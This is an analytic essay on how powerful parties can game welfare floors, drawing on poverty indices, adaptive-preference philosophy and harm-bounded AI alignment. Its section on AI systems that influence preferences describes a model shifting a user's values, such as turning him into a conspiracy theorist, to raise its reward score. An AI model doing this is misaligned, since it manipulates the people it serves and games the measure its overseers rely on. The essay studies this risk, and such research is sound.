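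This answers part of Pogge's charge. His comparison with Rome is also imperfect, because that pledge concerned hunger and he applies it to income. But McArthur concedes that officials also chose 1990 because it fitted past trends better and so reduced the pressure on world leaders. The defence doesn't work for child and maternal mortality, where the declaration did specify a baseline. It promised to cut both from "their current rates", and the officials moved those baselines to 1990 as well.

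In this case officials chose a baseline year in which poverty had been higher. They didn't make the baseline itself worse, since nobody in 2001 could change the poverty of 1990. The New York commission also chose a past period after the fact, but did so to exclude data that the companies had influenced. A baseline in the past is safe from later manipulation, so the main concern is who picks it and why.

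### Choosing the floor for an AI system

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four ways to set b_n, person n's floor in harm-bounded alignment, and leave open who should decide. The examples of manipulation below are inferences from their formulas.

The first is b_n = 0, which means nobody may do worse than under a random choice between the two options. Suppose the model always sends a villager 10 litres. If the other option was to send 50 litres, a random choice would give her 30 on average, so she scores −20 and the model fails. If the other option was to send nothing, a random choice would give her 5 on average, so she scores +5 and the model passes. Dominant bargainers who write the list of options can therefore meet this floor without giving anyone more, by pairing the policy they want with something worse.

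The mix of questions matters too, because the formula averages a person's welfare over all the questions the model will be asked. Suppose the model's answer to each routine question raises a villager's welfare by 1, and its answer to each question about drought lowers it by 8. If a tenth of the questions are about drought, her average is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the model passes. If a fifth are, her average is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and it fails. The river states could raise her average by sending the model thousands of routine questions, much as Uber and Lyft raised an average by removing idle hours from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues took the mix from their datasets and acknowledge that in practice it may not be known.

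The second option sets b_n at what person n would get on average if a randomly drawn participant decided each question, so the floor depends on who is in the draw. Suppose a villager gains 10 when someone on her side decides and loses 10 when an opponent does. If half the participants are on her side, her floor is 0. If the states add enough of their own people to reduce that share to a tenth, her floor drops to −8.

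The third option lets each person lose up to a fraction ε (epsilon) of the most she could gain. No value of ε is obviously right, so the parties would have to negotiate it, and doubling it doubles everyone's permitted loss. The permitted loss is largest for the people with the most to gain. If ε is 0.1, the floor permits a loss of up to 10 for a villager who could gain 100 from the model, but only 1 for someone who could gain 10.

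The last option, which is the strictest, sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all participants can reach together. It is also the easiest to lower. Suppose the states enter one participant whose reported preferences are the exact opposite of a villager's. Whatever the villager gains, this participant loses, so the highest level both can reach is zero. The strictest floor then guarantees no more than the first one did. A participant who claims to care very little about anything has a similar effect, because the common level can't exceed the most she could gain.

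### Floors that no objective can meet

If a villager gains 1 for every litre the model sends her and a state loses 1, no model can give both a welfare of at least 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a best model exists only if at least one model satisfies every floor. Their four options always meet this condition, but a negotiated number may not. Choosing at random, which is one of the four, gives everybody exactly zero.

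When no objective is admissible, the parties must either lower the floors or give up on the deal. If they give up, each state builds its own AI system and the villagers may have no floor. A state that would rather have its own system could therefore campaign for a very generous floor while appearing to be on the villagers' side.

More often, powerful parties would have reason to claim that a floor can't be met when it can. Wojtowicz and colleagues could calculate exactly what was achievable in their datasets because they had the features, the preferences and the questions. In a real negotiation, the AI system's developers would probably hold that information, and the villagers would have to trust them or find someone who could repeat the calculation.

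## Changing what the protected party wants or reports

Some floors measure welfare by the protected party's own satisfaction or preferences. Suppose the river states must keep the villagers' average rating of their water supply at 6 out of 10 or higher, and the villagers currently rate it at 4. The states could improve the supply, or they could leave it alone and get the villagers to expect less, use the rating scale differently or keep their complaints to themselves.

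### Why a rating can rise when the water stays the same

If the rating climbs to 6 and nobody has touched the wells, there are four possible explanations:

- Real adjustment: the villagers have learned to store rainwater and share the carrying, or the walk has stopped distressing them. Their lives are better than before.
- Adaptive preference: they have stopped wanting vegetable gardens because they could never water them. They are less frustrated but still have no gardens.
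- Changed use of the scale: they feel exactly as they did, but they now compare themselves with a village whose well ran dry, so they call the same feeling a 6.
- Pressure: the officials who run the pumps also run the survey, and the villagers fear that a low answer will cost them.

If the states caused the villagers to use the scale differently, or caused the pressure on them, they have gamed the floor, because the rating rose without a gain in welfare. Real adjustment is a gain in welfare, though the villagers may have achieved it without any help. With adaptive preferences, people disagree about whether someone who no longer wants a thing is still worse off without it.

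The remedies also differ. An anonymous survey reduces pressure but does nothing about adaptive preferences.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that an unconscious drive to escape frustration changes the fox's mind. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and from learning. Someone who learns that she prefers the country by trying both city and country life will probably still prefer it if she can return to the city, but a sour-grapes preference tends to reverse once the missing option comes back. The states could test for this by giving the villagers plenty of water for a few months and then asking again.

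Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarianism. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, it loses no satisfaction when it is kept from them, but that seems the wrong way to decide whether it has a complaint.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small things and to desire only what seems feasible, so their satisfaction understates their deprivation. Self-reported health has a related problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Sen on two Indian states. Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, which has very poor medical and educational facilities, has one of the lowest rates. Americans report more illness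 than Keralans do, so a health floor based on self-reports would send help to the United States first.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them about health. Then they began demanding clean water. Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee certain capabilities (things people are really able to do or be, such as being in good health), whether or not people complain about lacking them.

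Other philosophers think this argument makes it too easy to dismiss what poor people say. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argued that outsiders such as development workers can mistake a sensible choice among bad options for a damaged preference.

Khader argues that a woman who gives her husband the best food may value her own health but do so because she depends on his wages. The problem is then her limited options, and calling her preference defective invites outsiders to overrule her. Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference but narrows it to preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. She says outsiders who suspect such a preference should check by talking to the person. Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*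 (2009). She argued that anyone who dismisses disabled people's reports that their lives go well is assuming what they need to show, that disability is bad.

This objection applies less to a floor than to a policy that forces people to live differently. If the states pipe 50 litres to every house, a villager who likes walking to the well can still do so. The objection becomes stronger if the states pay for the pipes with money that the villagers would rather spend on a school.

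### Life satisfaction after disability

Research on disability shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used a British survey in which the same people rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 every year. For 61 people who became too disabled to work, the average was about 4.8 in each of the two years before, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later.

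They then estimated the recovery in the wider sample by comparing each person with themselves in other years. Among people who could still manage daily activities such as climbing stairs, the drop shrank by about half, from 0.41 points initially to 0.20 for those disabled throughout the previous three years. Among people who could not manage at least one of these activities, the drop shrank by about a third, from 0.60 to 0.41.

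The recovery disappeared when Oswald and Powdthavee used a technique that also compares different people with one another. They report that the psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation in the same surveys, and they think a similar difference in technique explains why.

Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who developed difficulty with everyday activities. Those whose difficulty was temporary returned on average to their earlier wellbeing, while those with lasting difficulty adapted much less. Some apparent adaptation may therefore be physical recovery. At onset, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 on a standardised scale, while the depression measure worsened by 0.27. A powerful party that could choose the measure would therefore have a reason to choose life satisfaction.

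Oswald and Powdthavee consider the possibility that disabled people merely change how they use the scale, rating themselves a 7 "bearing in mind that I am disabled". They reply that satisfaction stays below its level before the disability, which seems inconsistent with a fundamental change in language. But satisfaction would also stay below that level if people only partly changed how they use the scale. Oswald and Powdthavee have better evidence in a separate score for psychiatric distress, which also recovers, although it too relies on what people report.

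### Detecting a changed scale

King and colleagues devised a way to measure how differently people use a rating scale. People rate themselves and several invented characters, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Because everyone reads about the same characters, differences in the characters' ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

One set of vignettes concerns how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. All five characters lack clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports a candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote and "suffers in silence". The researchers replace each respondent's rating of herself with her position among the characters. She scores 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between him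 and the next character, and so on.

They tried this on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002, two years after Mexican voters voted out a long-ruling party. In the raw ratings, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans did. The correction reversed that order. 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters, and that they all understand each character's situation the same way.

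Suppose a villager rates both her water supply and that of Asha, a fictional woman who walks an hour for 30 litres, at 4. A year later she rates both at 6. Her position relative to Asha hasn't changed, so the rise probably reflects a change in how she uses the scale and not in her water supply. It could also mean that she now expects less for everybody, so the method doesn't cleanly separate a changed scale from an adaptive preference.

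If she instead rates herself at 6 and Asha still at 4, her life may have improved. But a frightened villager would give the same answers, because she has a reason to flatter the states about her own water but not about Asha's. Pressure breaks the first assumption, and the corrected ratings then show progress when she is only afraid.

Ordinary differences in how people use rating scales may matter less for large groups. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that these differences are largely idiosyncratic and have little connection to people's observable social characteristics, so many of them should cancel out in an average. Shifts caused by a campaign by the states would not cancel out, because the campaign would push everyone's answers in the same direction.

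### When a government has a happiness target

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) argue that a government judged by a happiness index will manipulate it, as governments have done with other indicators. Some stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, which lowered the official unemployment rate. Several European countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the monetary union.

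A government that can't manipulate a happiness index can switch to a different one. Researchers measure happiness by asking people about their life as a whole, by prompting them at random moments, or by calculating the share of the day they spend in an unpleasant state. Frey and Stutzer expect governments and pressure groups to choose whichever measure favours them. Citizens also have an incentive to distort the index by misreporting their happiness to influence policy.

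Their model of politics resembles the bargain over a floor. Politicians pursue a mixture of voters' happiness, private benefits and ideology, but must win enough votes to stay in office. When re-election looks safe, the need for votes no longer constrains them and they pursue their own goals. Protected parties outside a bargain have no votes with which to constrain those inside it.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, go further, arguing that nobody can trust a happiness index once it becomes a policy goal. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the cases Frey and Stutzer cite involve jobs and budgets, not happiness surveys. They still want governments to publish happiness measures, preferably several, to inform public debate.

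### AI systems that influence preferences

An AI system that talks to people every day could influence their standards one person at a time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that changes in response to what the system does. A person's reward function is the rule that scores outcomes by how much she values them.

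In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, then from the third step onwards, influencing him produces a higher total than not influencing him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. If the person's average long-run score after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

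The villager with a score of 7 and a floor of 9 is in Bob's position. A system could raise her score to 9 by getting her to mind fetching water less, even if her water and her walk stayed the same.

Several experiments show that conversation with AI systems can change people's preferences, at least a little. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI.

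Longer use may have longer-lasting effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics.

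That change need not be harmful. In shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may have just corrected a low expectation. Participants reported what they would choose, and the researchers did not track whom they later turned to.

People may not notice such influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of the AI did not predict whose values shifted. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found that people rated manipulative agents about as favourably as other agents. A floor that relied on villagers to report manipulation would therefore miss some of it.

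There is also evidence that preferences can be stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed in 2025 that it still reflected their preferences. Daily AI use in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period. However, it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and preferences about AI behaviour may be steadier than other preferences. None of these systems was trying to satisfy a welfare floor. A system that was would have a reason to look for larger and more lasting effects.

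### When the party that benefits caused the change

If the states caused the villagers to want less, whose preferences should the floor use? Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Three of these objectives could be adapted into rules for a floor.

The floor could use the villager's original preferences. Her score would then stay at 7 even if the states changed what she wants, but it also wouldn't reflect her own changes of mind. If she once liked brackish water and later learned that it makes people ill, the floor would still count it as a benefit.

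It could instead use the preferences she would have developed without the AI system. This allows her to learn from other sources, but somebody has to estimate those preferences, and the states may offer to do it.

The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of her that the system could produce would prefer that policy to the system doing nothing. A rule like this with a floor of 9 would reject the old policy, which scores 9 by her altered preferences but only 7 by her original ones, so the states would gain nothing by influencing her. But people's possible selves disagree about a great deal, and in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

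A less drastic rule would put the burden of proof on whoever benefits. If the states caused a rise in satisfaction, they could count it only if they showed that it rested on true information and that the villagers would accept the change knowing why the states had sought it. A leaflet explaining how to make well water safe might meet this test, but a campaign telling villagers that carrying water builds character would not. The villagers would still be free to decline the extra water, since the rule restricts the states, so ignoring their new wishes is less disrespectful than it may seem.

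This rule doesn't cover low expectations that the states did nothing to create. Elster warned against assuming that rulers cause the resignation they benefit from, because oppressed people often become resigned on their own. If the villagers gave up on gardens generations ago, the states can still benefit from their low expectations.

### Animals that suffer less from confinement

Farmers and breeders can alter the animals being protected. The best-known case is blind hens, which the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008). They seem less stressed by crowding than sighted hens and injure each other less. If only the hens' suffering matters, farmers apparently should keep blind hens, yet most people find the idea repugnant. Thompson presented this as a puzzle and was not recommending the practice.

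In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), Adam Shriver argued that if people will not give up factory farming, they should at least farm animals that suffer less from it. Pain has a sensory part, which registers an injury, and an affective part, which makes the pain unpleasant. Research on genetically altered mice suggested that scientists could reduce the affective part and leave much of the sensory part intact.

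If the alteration works, the hens really do suffer less. This isn't a case of adaptive preference, because the breeder has replaced the hens with different ones, and no hen has resigned herself to her conditions. Anyone who objects has to argue either that welfare includes more than the absence of suffering, such as seeing, exploring or living as hens normally do, or that the measurements miss some of the suffering that remains.

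The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been. Blind hens in a crowded shed might pass that test because the sighted hens they replace were so badly off.

A welfare floor can also let the farmer take the benefit of a change that makes hens less stressful to each other. Suppose the law caps measured stress at 10 units per hen, and each hen in a cage adds 2 units to the stress of every hen in it. The farmer can keep five hens per cage. If blind hens add only 1 unit each, he can keep ten in the same cage. Each hen is then as stressed as before, but has half the space and cannot see. A floor on space per hen would have prevented the crowding.

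### AI systems trained to report contentment

Developers have even more control over AI systems, because the same training that makes a model useful also shapes what it says about itself. No one knows whether any current model has welfare. Some developers now examine the question before releasing a model. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview includes a welfare assessment and findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

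In 83% of the interviews for that assessment, the model said training might have made its self-reports unreliable, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic treated its answers as evidence to check against its behaviour and the patterns of activity inside it. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* notes that Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as "broadly psychologically settled", the same phrase it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic found Opus 5 mildly positive about its circumstances, and that the model called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time.

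How strongly a model's report of contentment suggests that its situation is good depends on how likely the model would be to give the same report if its situation were bad. Suppose a model has welfare, and there is an even chance that its situation is bad for it. If it would report contentment 95% of the time in a good situation and 20% of the time in a bad one, a contented report lowers the chance that its situation is bad from 50% to about 17%. If training has made it report contentment 95% of the time in both cases, the report leaves that chance at 50%. Training may also have produced any doubts the model expresses about its own reports, so those doubts are unreliable in the same way.

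Self-reports can still show whether a model answers consistently across contexts and how its answers change between versions. If the developer has trained the model to be positive, a persistent, specific complaint is more informative than general contentment because it goes against the training. But reports cannot establish that a model feels anything, or that a contented model would be content without the training.

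A model's behaviour is a partial check on its reports. If a model says it is content but regularly chooses to end a certain kind of conversation, researchers have a reason to investigate. But training shapes choices as well as words. Internal measures can also depend on the model's words, because researchers often decide which internal patterns count as distress by seeing when the model writes about distress.

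A developer that finds signs of distress can change the work it gives the model, or it can change the model itself. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* interprets the assessment of Opus 4.8 as showing an attempt to fix problems with Opus 4.7 that caused new ones. This is not evidence that Anthropic trained a model to hide distress. But if a welfare floor for AI systems used self-reports, retraining a model to sound content would often be cheaper than changing its work. An outside assessor would need access to versions from before that training to notice the difference.

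## What headcount, gap and worst-off floors each reward

A floor that must hold for every person leaves no choice about whom to protect. Most practical floors let some people fall short, so somebody has to choose how to add up the shortfalls. Dominant bargainers will then try to keep the total within the limit while giving up as little as possible, so the method of adding up largely determines who gets help.

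### Why practical floors allow some shortfall

If every villager gets at least 50 litres, nobody is below the line, the total shortfall is zero and the worst-off villager has at least 50. A strict floor therefore satisfies every measure in this section.

Strict floors are expensive, though. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) examines cash payments in 23 countries with half of the world's extremely poor people, those living on less than $2.15 a day. Governments there don't know how much most households consume, so reaching the last poor household would in effect mean paying everybody. Reducing the poverty rate to 1% would cost only 19% as much as paying everybody $2.15 a day. A strict floor may also be impossible to meet, as when two people want opposite things from an AI system.

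A practical floor might instead limit the headcount, by requiring that at most 1% of villagers get less than 50 litres. It might limit the poverty gap, by requiring that the average shortfall stay under one litre, or protect the worst-off person, by requiring that nobody get less than 30 litres.

### The formulas

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, look back on a family of indices they introduced in 1984, which the World Bank now reports regularly:

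P_α = (1/n) × the sum of ((z − y_i) / z)^α over everyone whose y_i is below z

- n is the number of people in the population, including those who are not poor.
- y_i is person i's income, or another measure of how well off she is.
- z is the poverty line.
- α (alpha) sets how much extra weight large shortfalls get.

When α is 0, each poor person adds 1 to the sum, and P₀ is the headcount as a share of the population. When α is 1, each adds her shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, and P₁ is the poverty gap. When α is 2, each adds the square of that fraction, and P₂ is the squared gap. A poor person with twice another's shortfall counts the same in the headcount, twice as much in the gap and four times as much in the squared gap.

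Unlike a group average, none of these indices lets one person's surplus cancel another's shortfall. In the earlier group with welfare of 8, 6, 1 and 1, the average meets a floor of 4 even though two people fall below that floor by a total of 6.

Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed an index that combines the number of poor people, the depth of their poverty and the inequality among them:

S = H × [I + (1 − I) × G]

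- H is the headcount as a share of the population.
- I is the average shortfall of the poor, as a fraction of the line.
- G is the Gini coefficient of the poor people's incomes, which is 0 if they all have the same income and approaches 1 if one of them has nearly everything.

Sen's method weights each shortfall by rank. Among four poor people, the poorest person's shortfall has a weight of 4, the next poorest person's has a weight of 3, and so on.

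The worst-off person's level is the smallest y_i. The Foster, Greer and Thorbecke family of measures approaches this criterion as α grows, because in the limit only the poorest person matters.

### Who gets a limited budget

In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, Bourguignon and Fields (1990) asked how a government should spend a fixed budget to reduce each index as much as possible. They assumed the government knows everyone's income and can give any amount to any poor person, but cannot take money from anyone.

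Suppose the line is 10, the whole population is four people with incomes of 2, 5, 8 and 9, and the budget is 3. The table shows total gaps, not divided by n or z, because dividing would not change which policy does best.

| Policy | Incomes | Headcount | Gap | Squared gap | Sen index | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 4 | 16 | 94 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Lift the top two to the line | 2, 5, 10, 10 | 2 | 13 | 89 | 0.36 | 2 |
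| Give all 3 to the poorest | 5, 5, 8, 9 | 4 | 13 | 55 | 0.42 | 5 |
| Lift the person at 9, give 2 to the poorest | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 3 | 13 | 65 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Take 1 from the poorest to lift the person at 9 | 1, 5, 8, 10 | 3 | 16 | 110 | 0.52 | 1 |

Bourguignon and Fields prove that the pattern in the first four rows holds generally. To minimise the headcount, the government should spend on the richest of the poor, because everyone lifted over the line counts the same and these people need the least money to reach it. To minimise the squared gap, it should raise the poorest people to a common level, because a unit of money reduces the square of a large shortfall more than that of a small one. The plain gap falls by 3 whoever gets the money, as long as nobody ends up above the line.

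Dominant bargainers face the reverse problem. They want to meet a given limit at the lowest cost, but the money goes to the same people. If at most two people may be below the line, the cheapest way to comply without taking anything from anyone is to raise the people at 8 and 9 to the line, for a total of 3. If the squared gap may not exceed 55, the cheapest way is to give 3 to the person at 2.

### When the bargainers can also take

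The last row of the table shows a transfer that breaks the rule against taking money from anyone. Bourguignon and Fields note that only this rule stops a government from reducing the headcount further by moving money from the poorest to the richest of the poor. The headcount falls from 4 to 3, although the poorest person loses half her income. The gap doesn't change, but the squared gap rises to 110. A limit on the squared gap would therefore discourage this transfer, while a limit on the headcount would reward it.

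Dominant bargainers may also keep what they take. Under a headcount limit of two, they could use 3 to lift the top two people, take all 7 from the other two, and gain 4 overall. A headcount limit doesn't protect the people the bargainers choose to leave below the line.

The squared gap protects the poorest much better, but partly at the expense of people who are slightly less poor. Bargainers who could take money as well as give it would meet a limit of 55 by leaving all four people with about 6.3. This would cost the bargainers only 1.2 instead of 3, because the people at 8 and 9 would pay for most of it. None of these indices protects income above the line, so the bargainers could also reduce anybody else's income to 10 without changing any of the indices.

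The same reasoning applies to floors on an AI system's objective, although nobody appears to have tested it there. In the Community Alignment data, most of the welfare that everyone else lost to the floors went to protecting a small number of annotators. If a floor allowed 1% of the 2,387 annotators to fall below it, an optimiser could leave out the 23 whose protection would reduce everyone else's welfare the most, and nothing would limit how badly those 23 did.

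Restricting the transfers can change what a headcount target rewards. Subramanian (2004), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint*, considers a rule that the poorer of two poor people may never receive the smaller payment. In the example, lifting the person at 9 would then cost 4 instead of 1, because the other three must also receive at least 1 each. The rule also forbids taking from the poorest to pay someone less poor.

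### What crossing the line is worth

The Sen index can fall most when the money goes to the richest of the poor, to the poorest, or to a mixture. In the four-person example, it falls most when the top two are lifted. Bourguignon and Fields give a case where a mixture is best. In a population of 100 with a poverty line of $20, ten people are poor: one has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10.

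| Use of the budget | Sen index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0589 |
| Raise the nine poorest to about $10.02 each | 0.0494 |
| Lift the person at $19.90 and one person at $10 | 0.0493 |
| Lift the person at $19.90, then raise the other nine to about $10.01 each | 0.0450 |

Lifting the person at $19.90 to the line costs ten cents, and lifting anyone else costs at least ten dollars, so after the first lift the money does more good for the poorest people. In another of their examples, incomes are spread evenly between zero and the line. A small budget should go entirely to people just below the line, while a larger one should be split.

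This happens because the Sen index gives a fixed credit for moving a person over the line, even if she was only a cent below it. The squared gap gives almost no credit in that case. Because of the fixed credit, the Sen index can also reward taking from the poorest, as in the last row of the four-person table, where the index falls from 0.55 to 0.52.

There is a case for such a credit. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, distinguish the loss from being poor from the loss from being poorer. They draw on Adam Smith's remark that a day-labourer of his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone who can't afford the shirt suffers the full shame, however small the shortfall. Water can work the same way if a villager's crop dies without a certain amount.

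They propose taking an index such as the squared gap and adding a fixed penalty, δ (delta), for each person below the line. In the four-person example with a budget of 3, giving everything to the poorest is best if δ is below 10, the mixture is best between 10 and 24, and lifting the top two is best above 24. Once δ is above 16, taking 1 from the poorest to lift the person at 9 also improves the index. A penalty large enough to reflect a real threshold can therefore bring back the headcount's worst incentive, and dominant bargainers would have a reason to exaggerate how much the threshold matters.

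### When nobody can observe incomes

Bourguignon and Fields assume perfect information. Sahoo and colleagues study the more realistic case in which officials see only traits such as a household's size, location and belongings. They use part of each country's survey to train rules that set a payment for each type of household, then test the rules on the remaining households.

When incomes are uncertain, minimising the poverty gap favours households that are more likely to be poor. Suppose a farm labourer's household has an 80% chance of being below the line and a shopkeeper's has a 30% chance. An extra dollar reduces the gap only if the household that receives it is poor, so it reduces the expected gap by 80 cents if it goes to the labourer's household and 30 cents if it goes to the shopkeeper's. Sahoo and colleagues prove that minimising the gap always directs at least as much of any additional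 money to the poorer of two types of household, provided that one type is poorer throughout its distribution. The same is true of the squared gap but not of the headcount, because in some populations the best way to reduce the headcount is to favour the less poor type.

Reducing the poverty rate from 12% to 1% in the 23 countries would cost $170 billion a year with rules that minimise the gap. That is 5.5 times what the same reduction in the gap would cost with perfect information. Rules trained to minimise the headcount reached the same poverty rate at an equal or slightly higher cost. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the gap-minimising rules costs "little, if anything".

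The revised version, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people and finds the same. It also compares the gap-minimising rules with rules that maximise average log consumption, a common measure of welfare that gives more weight to gains for poorer people. With the same budgets, the gap-minimising rules came within 1% of the maximum on that measure.

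This result is reassuring for an honest planner, but it is weaker evidence about dominant bargainers. A perfect headcount-minimising rule would never cost more than a gap-minimising rule that achieved the same headcount. The trained headcount rules did worse because they had to estimate how many households of each type are just below the line, which is a harder statistical problem. Bargainers with detailed records on each villager, or a better algorithm, might again find it cheaper to favour the richest of the poor. The rules in the study also could not take money from anybody.

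### The worst-off person

A floor on the worst-off person's level prevents the bargainers from abandoning the poorest, which the headcount allows. *Social Protection and Economic Development* (Ravallion, Jolliffe and Margitic, 2018) finds that, in its data on developing countries, spending on social protection roughly halves the average poverty gap, but social assistance, one part of that spending, adds only 1.5 cents a day on average to the estimated lowest standard of living. Even indices that give extra weight to poorer people can improve while the very poorest gain nothing, so the lowest level is worth measuring separately.

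The worst-off person's level doesn't reflect how anyone above the minimum is doing, or how many people are close to it. If the four people in the example must each have at least 5, the bargainers could take a total of 7 from the people at 8 and 9 and give 3 to the poorest, leaving everyone with exactly 5. The worst-off level would rise from 2 to 5, but the gap would grow from 16 to 20 and the squared gap from 94 to 100. The worst-off level would also rise to 5 if the person at 2 died, which is an extreme case of the mortality paradox.

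A rule that maximizes the worst-off person's level has the opposite problem. If one villager lives on a mountain where each litre costs a hundred times as much to deliver, almost the whole budget could go to her. Subramanian mentions the criticism that such rules create a "dictatorship of the weakest". The strictest floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe is a rule of this kind, and uses total welfare only to choose among the models that do as well as possible for the worst-off.

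The minimum is also unusually sensitive to measurement error. Suppose every villager gets 50 litres, but the meters have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 litres. The lowest reading will average about 47 litres among ten villagers and about 43.5 among a thousand, although nobody is short of water. A single broken meter that reads zero would make the floor appear to fail completely, but would add only one person in a thousand to the headcount. The squared gap's sensitivity falls between the two, since one error that adds 40 litres to someone's shortfall can count as much as sixteen errors that add 10 litres each.

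The states could therefore reasonably ask to discard the lowest 1% of readings as probable errors. But that would also discard the readings of up to ten villagers who really were thirsty, which would turn the rule into a headcount limit of 1%.

Ravallion and colleagues point out two more problems with using the lowest income in a survey. Some people report very low incomes because of a temporary setback, such as an illness, and household surveys often miss homeless people and those living in institutions, who may be the poorest of all. They instead estimate the lowest lasting income as a weighted average of poor people's incomes, giving the most weight to the lowest. In the simplest version, each person's weight is proportional to her shortfall, and the estimate is z × (1 − P₂/P₁).

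For incomes of 2, 5, 8 and 9, this gives 4.1. The average is less sensitive to one bad reading, but it would be risky as the metric for a floor. If the top two people rise to the line, they drop out of the average and the estimate falls to 3.2, although nobody is worse off. The bargainers could also raise the estimate by pushing people who are at the line to just below it.

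## Which kinds of welfare measure are exposed to which tactic

A headcount, a gap or a minimum can summarise almost any measure of welfare. The choice of measure affects how easily dominant bargainers can change the floor's coverage, move harm to what it leaves out, influence its threshold or change the people it protects. A floor could rest on any of seven bases:

- Income or resources: what a person receives or has, such as wages or litres of water.
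- A multidimensional index: a combined score for several things, such as health, schooling and housing.
- Capabilities: what a person is really able to do or be.
- Preference satisfaction: how well outcomes match what she wants, judged from her choices or statements.
- Self-reported wellbeing: how she rates her own life or feelings.
- Prohibitions on listed harms: things that nobody may do to her, however much others would gain.
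- Consent or veto: no deal goes ahead unless she agrees.

### The angle between the metric and the goal

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by two properties. Risk is the random noise in a measure. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the real goal. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out how Baker captured this mismatch with an angle, β (beta):

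cos β = (d · y) / (|d| × |y|)

- d lists how much one unit of each action raises the goal.
- y lists how much one unit of each action raises the metric.
- d · y is the sum of the products of matching entries.
- |d| and |y| are the lengths of the two lists, found by squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root.

The cosine is 1 at an angle of 0 degrees, where every action raises the metric in proportion to its real value, and 0 at 90 degrees.

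Suppose the river states can work on the pump or on the path to the well. A unit of work on the pump raises the villagers' welfare by 3, and a unit on the path raises it by 4, so d = (3, 4). If the metric counts only litres, y = (1, 0), the cosine of the angle between d and y is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the angle is about 53 degrees. If the metric gives equal credit for both kinds of work, y = (1, 1), the cosine is 0.99, and the angle is about 8 degrees.

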